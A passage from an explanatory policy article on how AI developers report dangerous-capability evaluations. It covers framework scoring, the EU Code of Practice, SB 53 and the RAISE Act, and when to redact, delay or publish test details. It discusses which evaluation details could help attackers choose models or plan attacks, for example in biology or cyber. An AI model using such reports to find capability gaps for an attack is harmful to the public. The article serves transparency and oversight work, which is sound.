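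Much of the frameworks' language also left the companies free to decide later. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like a pause in development, and they often didn't make clear who had the final say. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audits. The researchers also found commitments that had weakened without a clear justification. They pointed out that without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company was improving its policy or loosening it.

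These scores are themselves uncertain. The study measured what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do, and it gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality. The scoring also required judgement, so a difference of two or three points between companies means little. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had led the work on the risk management framework that the criteria follow, and someone with a different view of good practice might weight the criteria differently. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have since revised their frameworks, so the individual scores are partly out of date.

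Still, the graded scores are more useful than a pass mark would have been. A pass mark of 50% would have failed all twelve companies and hidden that Anthropic scored four times as high as Cohere. Because the researchers published their reasons, a company that disagrees with its score can say which of the 65 judgements it thinks is wrong.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

The law now requires some of this disclosure, but the public gets less of it than regulators do.

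| Rules | Who receives the information | Do they ask for test scores? | Do they ask for uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | Yes, with elicitation and human baselines | In part |
| California's SB 53 | The public | Only a summary of results | Not specifically |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public and the state | Not in any set form | Not specifically |

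The EU Code comes closest to the checklist. It is voluntary, but a company can sign it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must give the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. The report must include the relevant test results, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines and other versions of the model. It must also explain when the company's case for releasing the model would stop holding, which is close to saying what would change the conclusion. METR (2025) is based on the Code and has separate headings for rigorous testing, independent assessors, and the contents and updating of these reports.

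The Code is less demanding about uncertainty. It requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can express the estimate as a probability distribution, a matrix or a description in words. They must publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive details. An outsider may therefore see only that a threshold was not crossed, while the AI Office has the full results.

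SB 53 gives the public more direct access. Large developers must publish their frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. But the law doesn't define a result, so "the model did not reach our threshold" may well be enough. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine could discourage precise promises, because it is much easier for a regulator to prove that a company missed a 50% cutoff than that it failed to act "as appropriate".

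New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required them to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the testing. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law, so a summary will probably satisfy it too.

A small addition to any of these laws would help by requiring developers who base a verdict on a test to publish the count, the interval and the cutoff, or explain why they are withholding them.

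### When details could help attackers or competitors

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this. A criminal could use a report to choose the best model for an attack, or to learn which step of a weapon project still needs a human expert. A competitor could copy the methods that produced a model's best results. Anthropic cited this concern about competitors as its reason for redacting much of METR's evidence on the pace of Anthropic's research.

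The danger varies a great deal from one detail to another, so it can't justify withholding everything.

| Detail | Use to an attacker or competitor | A reasonable way to disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Total score, interval and cutoff | Small | Publish with the verdict |
| Elicitation | Small for a general description, larger for exact prompts and tools | Publish the description and show reviewers the rest |
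| Which steps the model can and can't do | Possibly large, especially in biology | Show reviewers; publish broad groups |
| Unknown flaws found in real software | Very large until someone repairs them | Publish after the repair |

AISI and Irregular both published exact success counts for some of models' most dangerous abilities. Nobody can learn how to break into a network from the fact that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy 12 times out of 12. Criminals may learn from it that the model is useful to them, but they could already learn that from OpenAI's "Critical" rating. The objection to publishing such detail is stronger in biology, where a list of the steps a model handles well could help someone plan an attack.

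If an exact score seems too revealing, a developer can publish a range. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a score of 46 implied a 5% chance that the model was dangerous, while the verdict "not crossed" implied 2%. A reader who knew only that the score was between 40 and 50 would calculate about 4%, or about 6% if the range were 45 to 50. Either range keeps most of what the score adds to the verdict, as long as the boundaries are fixed in advance. Otherwise the developer could report a 49 as "between 30 and 50".

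Google gives a reason to also use broad ranges for estimates of harm. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, it called such estimates highly uncertain because there is so little historical data, but still found them useful for deciding which scenarios to study first. A reader needs only the order of magnitude for that purpose, and this gives an attacker hardly any useful information.

Delaying publication works well for details that will stop being dangerous. For example, once a software company has repaired a flaw, the tester can publish how the model found it. It is a poor solution for the score, because readers need it while they can still act on it. A developer that wants to wait should announce a publication date at the outset, so that outsiders notice if publication is late.

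Some details will stay dangerous for years, but developers can share them with outside reviewers. SB 53 allows developers to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material removed, justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. A reviewer who has seen that version can tell the public whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion. The reviewer should also state the verdict they would have given. METR did something like this when it suggested "roughly two" in place of Anthropic's "less than two", but its correction came months after the original statement. It would have been more useful to readers if Anthropic had published both on the same day.
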